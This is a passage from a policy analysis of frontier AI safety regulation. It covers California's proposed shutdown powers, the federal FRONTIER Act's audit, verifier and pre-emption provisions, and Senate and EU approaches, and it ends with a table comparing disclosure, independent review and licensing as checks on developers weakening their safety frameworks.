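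California may go much further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations on AI (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Under them, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and the state could shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. State standards would supply much of the missing baseline. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

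Congress could override any California law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

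The same two representatives revised their plan in July. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would fill several of the gaps in the table of functions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and to set criteria for a "material modification", which the bill defines only as a "significant change". Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to assess whether the framework is adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

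The bill's standard for adequacy requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would have to weigh two quantities that nobody can calculate well, and the developer would choose and presumably pay the verifier. This arrangement resembles delegated approval in aviation, although the verifiers would not be the developer's employees. To counter this conflict of interest, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

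The bill would not require a developer to get approval before reducing its commitments. As in California, a developer could make a material modification and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. It would have to meet the federal minimum but could drop any promise that exceeded it. The penalties would be heavier than California's because each day of a violation would count separately. A developer that withheld its reasons for a year could owe up to $365 million.

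The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. This emergency power would rarely help when a company removes a safeguard long before anything goes wrong.

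The bill would also override state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the California, New York and Illinois laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework that complies with the federal law. If the state duties ended immediately, this delay would create the kind of gap Khan warned about. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, nevertheless praised the revised bill's auditing provisions and narrower pre-emption in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

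The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, and the bill was still pending there in September (LegiScan, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senate negotiators have discussed something closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, described a draft that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Developers could challenge a decision in court. The draft would override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or decided who would run the safety tests. In November, three House members released an outline of another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan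 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

In the EU, developers submit their framework updates to the Commission for information and don't need its approval. The Commission could object to a weakened framework only after receiving it, and would have to show that the developer no longer met the AI Act's requirements. It probably couldn't stop a company from dropping a promise that went beyond those requirements.

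### What each arrangement would catch

The table shows how three possible arrangements would handle cases from the companies' frameworks and two more general problems. Under independent review, someone outside the developer's management must agree to a reduction before it takes effect. Under licensing, a regulator must also accept the framework before the developer may operate.

| Case | Disclosure only | Independent review | Licensing |
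|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause | The public learns the reasons afterwards | The reviewer decides first | The regulator decides first |
| Anthropic exempts more insiders in a footnote | Readers may notice if they compare the texts | Caught if the register is complete | Caught if the company classifies it correctly |
| OpenAI uses its clause about rivals | The public learns of it if OpenAI keeps its promise to announce it | Caught if using an exception counts as a change | Depends on the terms of the licence |
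| A framework promises little from the start | Visible but allowed | Missed unless the reviewer can reject the baseline | The regulator can refuse the licence |
| Staff test models less thoroughly under the same text | Usually missed | Usually missed without inspections | Inspectors may find it |

Licensing is the only one of the three options that would reliably address a weak baseline, but the regulator would have to know what a good baseline looks like. Even the FAA, with decades of experience, did not fully understand MCAS when it certified the 737 MAX. A new AI regulator would have less experience and would depend heavily on developers for information. If it licensed a poor framework, it would give that framework official credibility.

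Independent review would catch most of the reductions Anthropic has made to its safety framework, and the reviewer could identify them from the texts alone. But without a law, the reviewer has little authority, because a developer can choose a sympathetic one or end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. The developers most likely to weaken their safeguards are also the least likely to volunteer for review.

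A smaller legal change would provide some of the benefit. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let a developer explain a material modification up to 30 days after making it. Lawmakers could instead require the explanation 30 days before any reduction in safeguards takes effect, while letting developers tighten safeguards immediately. Nobody could veto the reduction, but regulators, employees and outside experts could object while the old commitment still applied. With such notice, outsiders could have asked, before Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025, whether the company met the original one.
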